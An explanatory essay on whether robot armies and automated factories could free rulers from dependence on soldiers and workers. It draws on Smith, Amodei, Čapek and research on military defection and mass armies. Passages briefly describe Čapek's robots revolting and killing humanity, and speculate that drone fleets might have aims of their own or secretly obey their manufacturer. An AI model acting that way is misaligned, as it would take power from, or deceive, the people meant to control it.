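# Fully automated military forces: could robot armies, supply lines and arms factories free rulers from needing soldiers and workers?

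## What is the argument, and who has made it?

In a fully automated military force, machines would do everything that soldiers, suppliers and arms workers do now. Nobody has one. Even in Ukraine, where drones cause most of the daily casualties, people still pilot, build and mend the drones and drive them to the front. The idea is about a century old, and a political argument has grown up around it. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, police, supply and produce for them, and have had to reckon with the possibility that those people would mutiny, strike or revolt. The argument is that a ruler with machines for all of this work would no longer have to take that risk into account.

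In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Rulers keep power only while enough soldiers and police obey them.
2. Rulers also need workers, to equip that force and to pay for it.
3. Both needs give ordinary people leverage, because people can refuse.
4. Machines could do all of the fighting, supplying and producing.
5. Machines obey whoever controls them.

So once rulers have the machines, the leverage disappears.

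That conclusion also assumes that people's only important leverage over their rulers is their usefulness. They might have other leverage, such as foreign allies or the ability to commit sabotage, and some rulers may not want to harm anyone.

### Some terms

"Rulers" loosely covers two groups that make up the ruling class, those who control the state's force and those who own most of its productive capital. They may be the same people, close allies or enemies. A president who commands a drone fleet still needs someone to supply the drones, and the owner of a robot factory can have an army only if the state tolerates it. The two groups also have different things to fear, since owners are the first to be hurt by a strike and presidents by a mutiny.

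A human steers a remotely operated system from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The AI company Anthropic draws the same line in its *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, for choosing targets as well as for attacking them. The difference matters a great deal politically because a drone pilot can still refuse to attack, even though he is safer than a rifleman and may find killing easier.

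Every fighting force has a logistics tail, the people and equipment that supply, repair, transport and administer it. Drones have not obviously shortened this tail. In *The future of war is the future of society*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that there is very little Ukrainian infantry near the front and that casualties have shifted towards drone operators and logistics troops.

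Full automation means that no step needs human labour, from raw materials to the use of force, and that people at most give the orders. Partial automation is everything short of that. In a force with ten thousand machines and forty technicians whom nobody can replace, each technician has something close to a veto, but the rest of the population has no leverage. A ruler can pay so few people very well, or watch them very closely. For everyone else, this may be nearly as bad as full automation, though the ruler still depends on the technicians.

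### What would have to be true

The argument depends first on whether soldiers' refusal to obey at least sometimes decides if a ruler survives, and whether rulers know this and hold back because of it. This is a question for historians, and showing that soldiers sometimes mutiny is not enough to answer it. It comes before the others because, if a frightened government can nearly always find some regiment willing to shoot, human soldiers restrain it very little and replacing them with machines changes very little.

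The argument also relies on the historical claim that being needed gives people power, which is less certain than it looks. A state that needs a million soldiers can win them over with votes and pensions, but it can also conscript them. For the argument to hold, the need for soldiers and workers must have won people something they would not otherwise have got, and must still help protect it. If rights now depend on courts, habits and elections that would continue without mass armies, losing the army jobs would matter much less.

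The argument also depends on engineering, where automating the army and automating the factory are separate problems. If machines did all the fighting and carrying but people still assembled them, a ruler would no longer face mutiny but could still face a strike, at least until there were enough machines in stock to outlast one. If factories ran themselves but the police were still human, owners could ignore their workforce, while the head of state would still have to worry about armed people refusing orders. Removing both risks requires automating both, so evidence about drones at the front settles less than half of the question.

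The argument assumes that machines obey whoever controls them, but several parties could have some control over a drone fleet: its commander, its manufacturer, its software supplier, the people who install updates and possibly an intruder in the network. For the premise to hold, one of them must have secure and undivided control, and the machines must have no aims of their own. If either condition failed, the ruler's plan would be spoiled, but the public would not necessarily benefit, since people would be no freer under an army that secretly obeyed its manufacturer than under one that obeyed a president.

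Even if every premise is true, two questions remain. The first is whether people could still resist a mostly automated force, which would exist for years before a fully automated one. The second is how rulers would treat a population they did not need. The premises don't cover rulers' motives, and a ruler who depends on nobody could pension people off as easily as neglect or kill them. The case for rules on such armies depends on the answers to both questions.

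### Čapek's robots

The play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, brought the word "robot" into English. His robots are artificial workers of synthetic flesh, made by the hundred thousand by a company on a remote island. In the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, one robot replaces two and a half workmen. It costs 150 dollars fully dressed, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Domin, the general manager, expects that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will be poor. Alquist, the company's builder, points out that all the workers in the world will be unemployed.

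By the second act, the ten years have passed. Domin's wife Helena recalls that workers in America revolted and smashed the robots, that people gave the robots firearms to use against the rebels, and that governments then made them soldiers and fought many wars. Newspapers in her drawing room report that robot infantry fired on the crowd during a rebellion in Madrid, leaving nine thousand killed and wounded, and that robot soldiers killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more robots for their armies.

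Čapek also considered refusal, the equivalent of a human soldier who will not shoot. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to the stamping mill. Domin calls it "a flaw in the works that has to be removed."

The last premise then fails because the head of the physiological department, at Helena's wish, has secretly altered the formula to make some robots more like people. He altered only a few hundred, but they are enough to lead a revolt, which succeeds because robots already do the soldiering and far outnumber human beings. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A play is not evidence, but in the earliest well-known telling of the story, the owners are destroyed by their own workforce after one insider tampered with it. The later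 versions mostly rest on the assumption that this won't happen.

### Smith's Robot Lords

Noah Smith gave the argument its modern form in two closely related pieces: a March 2014 blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, and an essay for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, which he has since dated to 2013. Smith writes that around 1400, warrior-noblemen who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield, until guns let a farmer with two weeks of practice shoot one off his horse. From then on, he argues, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Because guns stayed cheap and easy to learn, guerrillas with AK-47s could still wear down the richest states. Smith calls this period the age of People Power. George Orwell had drawn a similar link between cheap weapons and popular power in 1945.

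Smith argues that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry "at any scale", the few will be able to do what they like to the many, and tyrants will no longer have to care about public opinion. People who expect robots to take most jobs often propose taxing the owners to pay everyone else an income, but Smith doubts that owners with private robot armies would put up with the tax. He fears the day when the richest one per cent neither need nor fear the other ninety-nine. He compares such a country to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments live more off natural resources than off their people's work and spend heavily to keep those people from rebelling. In the extreme case, he imagines the rich living on walled estates with robot servants and guards, while machines keep the hungry crowds outside away from the farms and mines.

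The essay is vivid, but its argument has some gaps. A robot army can be cheaper than infantry and still need thousands of pilots, mechanics and factory hands. Smith's price threshold would therefore be reached well before full automation, and until then those people could still mutiny or strike. Robots do all the work in his final scene, but by then he calls it a thought exercise. The history is also thin in places. Smith concedes that People Power also built the tyrannies of Stalin and Mao, but replies that even they "still had to win hearts and minds to hold power". This is weak support for the idea that popular opinion restrained them, since both men died in office and the milder regimes came after them. Smith openly hedges his largest claim, saying that the gun "might have been" what freed Europe's peasants, but that it might also have been the printing press, capitalism or the sailing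 ship.

The label caught on, and in 2015 an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) used "the Robot Lord scenario" for an economy that runs on the demand of a tiny, very rich elite after automation has put the poor out of work. This answers an objection Smith had skipped, that owners need customers, because the owners might need only one another as customers.

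In November 2025 Smith wrote on his blog that his prediction had been "utterly vindicated". He quotes the old essay at length, but leaves out the passages on People Power and stops before the Robot Lords appear. He defends only the forecast that drones would displace infantry, against people who had told him that jamming would defeat drones or that they would lack firepower. He has a good case on that narrower point. But he also says that humans still pilot the drones. Jamming cuts the radio link, so crews fall back on spools of fibre-optic cable, operators have to stay fairly near the front, and the supply of skilled operators limits how many drones can fly at once. Smith had written in the old essay that the drones of the time were "just remote-control weapons", and had expected autonomy in "the next couple of decades". That part of the forecast is still open, although he notes that Ukraine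 has experimented with autonomous swarms.

His political worry has also changed, and in the 2025 essay it is about countries falling behind other countries. Smith expects war to need more capital and knowledge as human labour drops out of it, thinks China is adapting fastest, and wants America to keep the core benefits of liberal democracy while it changes. He neither withdraws nor argues for the claim that robot armies would end popular power. His drone forecast was a separate prediction, so its success does not support the Robot Lords prediction.

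### Amodei's ten million drones

Smith mostly pictured an armed population that could fight back, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focuses on refusal within the ruler's own forces. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that autocrats today can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to how cruel they will be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have that limit. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI and all coordinated by a still more powerful one. Such a swarm might beat any army in the world, and it might also follow every citizen around.

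The Chinese Communist Party heads his list of those who might misuse these tools. Democracies with strong AI industries come second, for a reason close to premise 1. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass those safeguards. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". AI companies, presumably including his own, are also on the list, though he notes that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

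Amodei also considers an objection that Smith never did, that rival powers would keep one another in check. He answers that they might, but that each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. He seems right on this point, because a balance of power between states doesn't protect people from their own governments.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continues, "which is not certain". He expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them, so physical jobs would protect people for a little while at most. Premise 4 depends on this forecast, which nobody has yet shown to be true in a mine or a shell factory.

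The most widely repeated image came a month later. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, in the interview published in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei asked viewers to suppose "an army of 10 million drones" controlled by one person or a handful. He said the country needed to talk about "who is holding the button and who can say no". By 7 March, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) had reported the warning and explained that soldiers follow orders but can question or refuse unlawful ones, while drones would carry out commands automatically.

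If each drone needs its own pilot, flying ten million drones at once takes ten million pilots, several times the size of any army today. If one person can supervise a thousand drones, it takes ten thousand people, roughly a division. Those people might still refuse orders, though a ruler could choose them with care. Only full autonomy reduces the number to the one person in Amodei's example, and even then somebody has to maintain the machines.

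In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic was "not categorically against" such weapons. He said that today's AI is far too unreliable for the job, but that democracies may one day need these weapons because their adversaries will have them. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to influence regulation, which Amodei rejects. The company has an interest in how governments regulate AI, so readers have reason to discount his timelines somewhat, but the accusation has no bearing on whether soldiers' consciences hold rulers back.

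Other writers have worked on single parts of the argument. The research group Forethought has written about AI-assisted coups. Peter Frase wrote about people whose labour nobody needs, and "Gradual Disempowerment" later covered the same subject. The claim about soldiers is older than all of this work and, unlike the forecasts, it can be checked against a long record. Amodei gives it two sentences before he turns to the drones.

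## Have rulers fallen when soldiers refused to fire?

Soldiers declined to attack the crowds in Prague in 1989 and Tunis in 2011, and the rulers lost power. Rulers stayed in power in Beijing in 1989 and Bahrain in 2011, where soldiers fired. There are more examples of both outcomes, so examples alone can't settle whether rulers depend on their soldiers' willingness to shoot.

### The thesis about loyal armies

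The English writer Katharine Chorley made the classic argument about the army's role in revolutions in her 1943 book *Armies and the Art of Revolution*. According to The Spectator's *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), her main thesis was that the political position of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. The sociologist D. E. H. Russell reached a similar conclusion in a 1974 book. The political scientist Zoltan Barany reduces both books to the claim that a revolution fails if the army stays intact and the government uses it effectively. In *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013), he adds that a revolution needs the army's support, or at least its neutrality, to succeed.

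The words "uses it effectively" make the claim hard to refute, since after any successful revolution someone can say that the government used its army badly. The Shah of Iran had about 400,000 men in 1978 and personally oversaw every promotion above the rank of major. His generals were so used to waiting for him that they could not act boldly when he faltered. Soldiers did fire on crowds, but the monarchy still collapsed. An obedient army is of little use to a ruler who hesitates or flees, and this would also be true of an army of machines.

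### The statistics

The best-known figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to end a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The study counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. It defined defection as "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders", so neither ordinary desertion nor resignations from the civil service counted.

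Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones.

Defection multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, meaning the number of full successes for each failure, by 46. The chance of success did not itself rise 46-fold, which would be impossible for any campaign that already had a one-in-ten chance. If campaigns without defections succeeded as often as they failed, campaigns with them would succeed about 46 times for each failure, and the chance of success would rise from 50 to 98 per cent (leaving partial successes aside). For violent campaigns, the effect of defection was not statistically significant.

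But many campaigns won without any mass defection. On these percentages, out of every 100 nonviolent campaigns, about 28 succeeded with a mass defection and 25 without one. At most 72 campaigns therefore had no mass defection, so at least about 35 per cent of those succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats sometimes abandon a regime when its soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

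They also warn that their design cannot establish causes. The dataset records each campaign as a single peak year, so it doesn't show whether soldiers defected before or after the regime began to collapse. Soldiers who expect the government to fall soon have good reason not to shoot anyone for it, so some defections must result from the regime's failure. The sample probably also overrepresents successful campaigns, because campaigns that a government crushed at the start tend to go unrecorded.

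Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolent campaigns increase defection "limited and mixed", and blame measures that lump different kinds of disloyalty together. They find that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, whereas soldiers are more likely to desert or switch sides during violent ones. Shirking may be the hardest kind for a ruler to deal with, because it is hard to court-martial a patrol for arriving late.

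Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, identified 40 "endgames" between 1946 and 2014. In each, mostly peaceful protests threatened a dictator, his police had failed to contain them, and his survival depended on the army.

| What the army did | Cases | Ruler lost power |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against the protesters | 19 | 12 |
| Stood aside or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 (within a year) |
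| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

Rulers survived in 7 of the 19 cases where the army fired and in 2 of the 21 where it did not, so they survived almost four times as often when the army obeyed. This is only a rough comparison, because there are few cases and it does not control for other differences between them.

Most rulers whose armies fired still fell. Croissant and colleagues attribute this mostly to pressure from inside the ruling coalition and to shifting allegiances. In Poland, the army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, and soon afterwards the Politburo removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. Thailand's king made military rulers step down in 1973 and 1992 after their troops killed demonstrators. In Venezuela in 1958, soldiers mutinied after a violent crackdown and the dictator fled. Robot troops would have prevented the mutinies in Venezuela, but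 the Politburo removed Gomułka without a mutiny.

Croissant and colleagues cite a dataset in which only 7 per cent of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012 fell to nonviolent mass protests, while a third fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders. Soldiers have threatened rulers more often by plotting coups than by refusing to shoot. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

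### Why soldiers obey or refuse

Barany gives most weight to whether the army is united, then to how the regime has treated it and what the generals think of the regime. He argues that conscripts sympathise with a popular revolt because they are a cross-section of society, while volunteers tend to follow their commanders. He lists successful revolts against conscript armies in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine, Lebanon, Kyrgyzstan, Tunisia and Egypt, and failures against professional forces in Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain. The pattern is weaker than it looks from this list, because Iran conscripts its young men, and so did Syria, whose army fired on protesters in 2011.

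Ties between soldiers and protesters probably matter most when they are missing altogether, because the army comes from one community and the protesters from another. The crowd's diversity predicts little about whether the army will attack. Barany says that soldiers will attack a crowd of radical young men far more readily than one with women, children and people of many political views, but Croissant and colleagues found broad, diverse movements in 19 of the 21 cases where the army abandoned the ruler and in 15 of the 19 where it attacked.

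Good pay helps keep an army obedient, but not reliably. Egypt's army was well paid and ran a substantial part of the economy, yet its officers resented losing influence to the internal security services and despised Hosni Mubarak's son Gamal, whom Mubarak was grooming to succeed him. Nepstad (2016) concludes that security forces side with nonviolent protesters when doing so protects their own financial and political interests.

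Fear of punishment can affect whether soldiers stay loyal to a regime. Barany suggests that soldiers in Burma in 2007 may have realised they could be killed for changing sides if the uprising failed. Officers who have tortured or killed for a regime worry instead that a new government will put them on trial. Among the armies in the endgames, 14 of the 25 with troubling human rights records used force against the protesters, compared with 5 of the other 15. Officers have less to consider when defection carries no penalty. Garrido and Roncken (2020) report that officers in Ecuador and Bolivia who withdrew support from their presidents suffered no consequences.

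Dworschak argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that security forces join the opposition partly because they expect it to win, and Kingma Neu (2018) finds that larger campaigns make defection more likely. Each soldier's decision therefore depends on what they expect the others to do. If most expect the army to stay loyal, it does, but a rumour that one regiment has defected may be enough to make the rest follow. This helps to explain why some armies appear loyal for decades and then collapse within days. Machines could also affect human soldiers before replacing them, since a soldier who believes that loyal drones will win anyway has less reason to refuse to fire.

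### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready to stop them. East Germany's parliament had endorsed the killings in Beijing that June, and a militia commander had threatened in the local paper to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Some militiamen did not report for duty. The crowd was much larger than Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, had expected, and he telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. He got no decision, so he told the police to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called back to approve after the march was over.

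Nobody in Leipzig refused an order to open fire, because nobody gave one. Croissant and colleagues still count East Germany among the armies that abandoned their rulers, since the army stayed in its barracks. Nine days after the march, Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as party leader because they worried that his hard line would bring them all down. By then the Soviet Union was unwilling to use its troops to save him. It is hard to say how much the militiamen's doubts contributed, but an official sure of his men would have had less reason to telephone Berlin.

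On 20 May 1989 the Chinese leadership declared martial law and ordered troops into the centre of Beijing. Crowds blocked the roads and pleaded with the soldiers, and the columns withdrew, but the leadership did not withdraw the order. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th went in without him. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June, troops from several regions shot their way towards Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of unarmed people in and around it. A few soldiers fraternised with the demonstrators, but no whole unit joined them.

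China's party lacked the usual safeguards against soldiers refusing to fire. Croissant and colleagues code it as having no rival force to balance the army and no ethnic or kinship selection of officers, and the army as having no record of large-scale abuses for which it might fear punishment. The army still fired. Xu was about as senior as an individual refuser gets, yet his refusal delayed his army very little. Refusal protects a crowd when many people refuse at once, or when those at the top fear that many will.

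### Egypt and Bahrain, 2011

On 28 January 2011, crowds overwhelmed Egypt's police and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later, the army announced that it would not use force against the people. On 2 February, when Mubarak's supporters rode horses and camels into the protesters in Tahrir Square, soldiers mostly stood by. On 11 February, Mubarak resigned and a council of generals took power. Its head, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, later said that nobody had asked the army to fire on the protesters.

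Erica Chenoweth's own figures made defection look powerful, but she uses Egypt as a warning in *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation*, on Dawson College's website (2017). She writes that the masses seem to have compelled one part of the regime to turn against the other, then adds, "Or perhaps that isn't what happened at all." Later events support her doubts. In July 2013 General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and the following month security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in a single day. Egypt still had a conscript army, but the officers who had been willing to lose Mubarak would not give up their own position.

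Bahrain's Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. It has kept Shia citizens largely out of the armed forces and filled the ranks with Sunnis, many of them from abroad. On 17 February 2011, police cleared protesters from the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, killing several, and the next day soldiers fired on people trying to return. In mid-March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the king. Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout again, and the king stayed in power. Barany thinks the foreign troops made the crackdown easier but probably did not affect the army's decision to back the king, because the protesters never had a chance of winning over its soldiers.

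### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, led mostly by young people. Security forces used tear gas and live rounds, and within days the United Nations reported at least 22 deaths. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government and appointed a general as prime minister, but the protests continued.

On 11 October, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit urged other security forces to disobey orders to shoot. They drove into the centre of the capital with the protesters, and the next day the unit claimed control of the armed forces and named a new chief of staff. Part of the gendarmerie also sided with the protesters. President Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October parliament impeached him. The same day, a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. He became president three days later.

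This is the clearest case of the six. Security forces had been shooting at protesters when one unit, CAPSAT, publicly refused to continue. Others followed, and President Rajoelina fell within days. But CAPSAT had also helped put him in power in 2009, so its revolt was the latest in a series of army interventions. The unit manages the army's personnel and its administrative and technical services. A president who automated his infantry but left people running the stores and payroll could still face a similar revolt.

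### Iran, January 2026

The protests in Iran began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers at Tehran's Grand Bazaar demonstrated against the collapse of the currency, and soon spread across the country. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet. *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), by the Center for Human Rights in Iran, draws on interviews with eyewitnesses in smaller cities and dates the shoot-to-kill orders to between eight and nine that evening. Witnesses described snipers, laser sights and heavy machine guns. The Revolutionary Guards, the state's parallel army, and their volunteer militia, the Basij, did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January. If any soldiers refused to fire, they did not stop the crackdown, which ended the protests.

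Nobody knows how many people died. The government's figure is 3,117, including members of the security forces. Anews' *Death toll in Irans recent unrest surpasses 7,000, says US rights group* (2026) reports that the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had counted 7,002 dead by 11 February, including 214 security personnel, and was reviewing another 11,730 cases. If all of those cases were confirmed as deaths, the total would be about 18,700. According to Liberal.gr's *Ιράν*, the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights counted at least 3,428 dead protesters and thought the toll might exceed 20,000. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* gives the highest claim, 35,000 to 40,000, which is about five to six times HRANA's confirmed count.

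HRANA's figure is probably the best minimum estimate. *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by TRT World, notes that the group verifies each death through activists in Iran and was accurate in earlier unrest, though the AP could not independently check the toll. Even the government's number is very large for an operation that took place mostly over two days.

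The state survived the protests. Ali Khamenei ceased to be Supreme Leader on 28 February, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. HRANA had counted nearly 53,000 detentions by February. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026, in *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, that the authorities were still making arrests.

### How rulers already work around their soldiers

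The Guards date from 1979, the year the Shah's army failed to save him. Iran's new rulers did not trust the army they inherited. Most dictators in the 40 endgames had taken similar precautions. In 28 cases, the regime kept at least one separate security organisation to balance or spy on the army, and in 17 it chose soldiers or officers by ethnicity, sect, tribe or family. This is fairly good evidence that rulers worry about refusal and coups before either happens.

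Choosing people by origin works better than setting up rival forces. The army used force for the ruler in 11 of the 17 cases with ethnic or similar selection, and in 8 of the other 23. In Syria, according to Nepstad, Alawites made up 11 per cent of the population but held over 90 per cent of the senior security and officer posts. The army used force for the ruler in only 12 of the 28 cases with a rival force, compared with 7 of the 12 without one. Regular soldiers resent a pampered guard, and the guard may not be loyal either. In Ethiopia in 1960, the emperor's own Imperial Guard attempted a coup while he was abroad.

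Specialised forces, such as riot police, seem less prone to this problem. According to Peace Science Digest, Dworschak estimates that moving from minimal to moderate specialisation cuts the likelihood of defection in an average country from 76 to 14 per cent. He found no such benefit from forces set up to guard a ruler against a coup. The Soviet Union generally sent conscripts to distant republics in units of mixed nationality, where they would have had few neighbours or relatives in any crowd.

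Governments may be getting better at resisting nonviolent campaigns. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find that the success rate of these campaigns has fallen since 2001. They also find that protesters now more often commit some violence, which could be part of the reason.

These methods all have drawbacks. Kingma Neu points out that dividing an army and promoting people for loyalty often make it worse at fighting. A king can recruit foreigners only while he can pay them, and a dictator from the majority group in a fairly uniform country has no loyal minority to recruit. Every substitute force is also made up of people, who can bargain, plot or lose their nerve.

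### How much restraint would automation remove?

Of the 21 dictators whose armies stood aside or turned on them, two survived. By a crude estimate, about eight would have survived if obedient machines had given them the same survival rate as the dictators whose armies fired. The total across all 40 endgames would then have risen from nine to about fifteen, a substantial increase, but most of the dictators would still have fallen.

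This estimate could be too high, because human armies probably fire more readily for rulers who look likely to win, and a hopeless regime might not last long even with robots. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every occasion when a ruler made concessions early because he doubted his troops, as well as coups, which have removed far more autocrats than protests have. How many of those coups automation would prevent depends on who controls the machines.

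Robots would also help some rulers much more than others. Bahrain's king and Iran's leadership already have forces that will shoot, so robots would mainly save them money and worry. Rulers like Madagascar's Rajoelina or Tunisia's Ben Ali, whose soldiers came from the same population as the protesters, would gain the most. Automation would give them a force willing to fire on protesters, which today requires a sectarian divide, an ideological militia or a great deal of oil money.

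Amodei's point that humans often have limits to their cruelty is true of many individuals, but a force that its rulers have carefully selected can have a very high limit, as the Guards and the Basij showed over two days in January. Human obedience is perhaps less dependable over years than over a few days. Bashar al-Assad's elite units attacked protesters in 2011, and many other soldiers deserted afterwards. He held on, with Russian and Iranian help, until late 2024, when his remaining soldiers abandoned their posts during a rebel offensive and his government fell in less than two weeks. Machines would not have deserted, unless their makers had trained them to refuse some orders.

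## Did the need for soldiers and workers win ordinary people political power?

A ruler who doubts his soldiers can select them more carefully, as Bahrain's king did, or give them a better reason to fight. In the largest wars, many governments have given them a better reason by extending the vote, granting pensions and taxing the rich. The German sociologist Max Weber thought democracy had started this way and called its basis "everywhere purely military in character". Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, trace the idea to an Athenian pamphlet, probably from the fifth century BC, when poor citizens rowed the city's warships.

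If Weber was right, an army of machines would remove the original reason for sharing power.

### Andreski's ratio

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that serves in the military or that the military otherwise uses. He expected inequality to narrow as the ratio rises towards the point where most men fight. When a few armoured horsemen do all the fighting, he expected steep inequality because the rulers can win their wars without everyone else.

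Andreski attached a condition to this, writing that rulers must win people over "if the willing cooperation of the masses is militarily essential" (quoted in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008). Cooperation has to be willing to give people leverage, because rulers can force people to take part in a war, as with galley slaves. He therefore also considered how easily rulers could suppress people and how strictly an army subordinated its members. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski*, he expected modern armies to combine mass mobilisation with strict subordination, and society to become more stratified as a result.

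Communist states raised large armies without giving ordinary people political power. About 34 million people served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War, more than a sixth of the population, but Stalin held no competitive elections afterwards, and his police sent many returning prisoners of war to labour camps. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) linked Marxist rule to the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people. It argued that the structure of a regime shapes the size of its army, which reverses Andreski's cause and effect. A government that already controls everyone's job and movements can put a great many people in uniform without their consent.

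### Tilly and the price of war

Rulers also need workers to pay for, feed and arm their soldiers. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built their states largely as a by-product of preparing for war. A war cost more than a king's own estates could yield, so he taxed his subjects, and they hid their goods or rebelled. It was often cheaper to bargain, so rulers conceded assemblies and courts in return for money, and much later pensions and votes.

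How much power people won depended on what they had to bargain with. Dutch merchants could move their money or decline to lend it, and the towns that financed the Dutch army kept considerable control over it. Russia had few rich towns to tax. Its tsars gave nobles land in return for military service. As the state's need for peasant labour grew, the tsars took away the peasants' freedom by tying them to the land, so that the nobles would have someone to work it.

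After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, labour was scarce across the continent. Serfdom faded in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no rights. A ruler or owner who needs someone's work has a reason to pay for it, but also a reason to take it by force. Premise 3, that the need for people gives them leverage, therefore holds only where force costs more than paying. A government of machine owners would at least have no reason to enslave people, because it would not need their labour.

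### Railways and muskets

Smith's age of People Power begins with the gun, around 1400. If guns had made rulers depend on ordinary people, armies should have drawn in a larger share of the population as guns spread. Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and their averages for years of war look like this:

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
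|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Military forces grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of the population serving hardly changed. Guns were standard equipment throughout the period.

Onorato and colleagues attribute the change to railways. Without them, armies had to carry their supplies or take food from the land they crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in 1859, in its Italian campaign against Austria. After that year, great powers at war fielded about two million more men on average and mobilised a further 2.1 per cent of their populations. The study found no significant rise after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars treat as the birth of the mass army. France's levy of 1793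 produced an army of about 732,000, or 2.7 per cent of the population, but the share had fallen to 1.7 per cent by 1795. France mobilised more than 15 per cent of its population in the First World War.

Until the late nineteenth century, most armies recruited poor men and kept them in the ranks with savage punishments. Until 1872, a Frenchman with money could legally pay someone to serve in his place. Rulers also hired abroad. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch Republic's forces while it was a great power, and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. With a loan and some desperate men, a king could raise an army without the goodwill of ordinary farmers.

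Some historians think that gunpowder armies weakened representative government. Brian Downing argued in 1992 that early modern warfare destroyed parliaments in continental Europe that could have developed into modern democracies. In Japan, warlords adopted firearms enthusiastically after 1543, and in 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had nearly finished unifying the country, confiscated the peasants' weapons. Ticchi and Vindigni reply to Downing that professional armies fought the wars he describes, so his argument doesn't refute their theory of mass armies. They are right, but this history counts against Smith's account of the gun. Great powers needed millions of ordinary men for about a century, starting some four hundred years later than he suggests.

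### Votes in wartime

Within that century, the link between military service and votes is real but narrow. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,371 country-years from 1817 onwards in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the male franchise 47 times in those years. The paper compares countries with and without conscription, in war and in peace, while allowing for income, urbanisation, inequality in landholding, and dependence on oil and minerals, which may let a government do without its citizens' cooperation.

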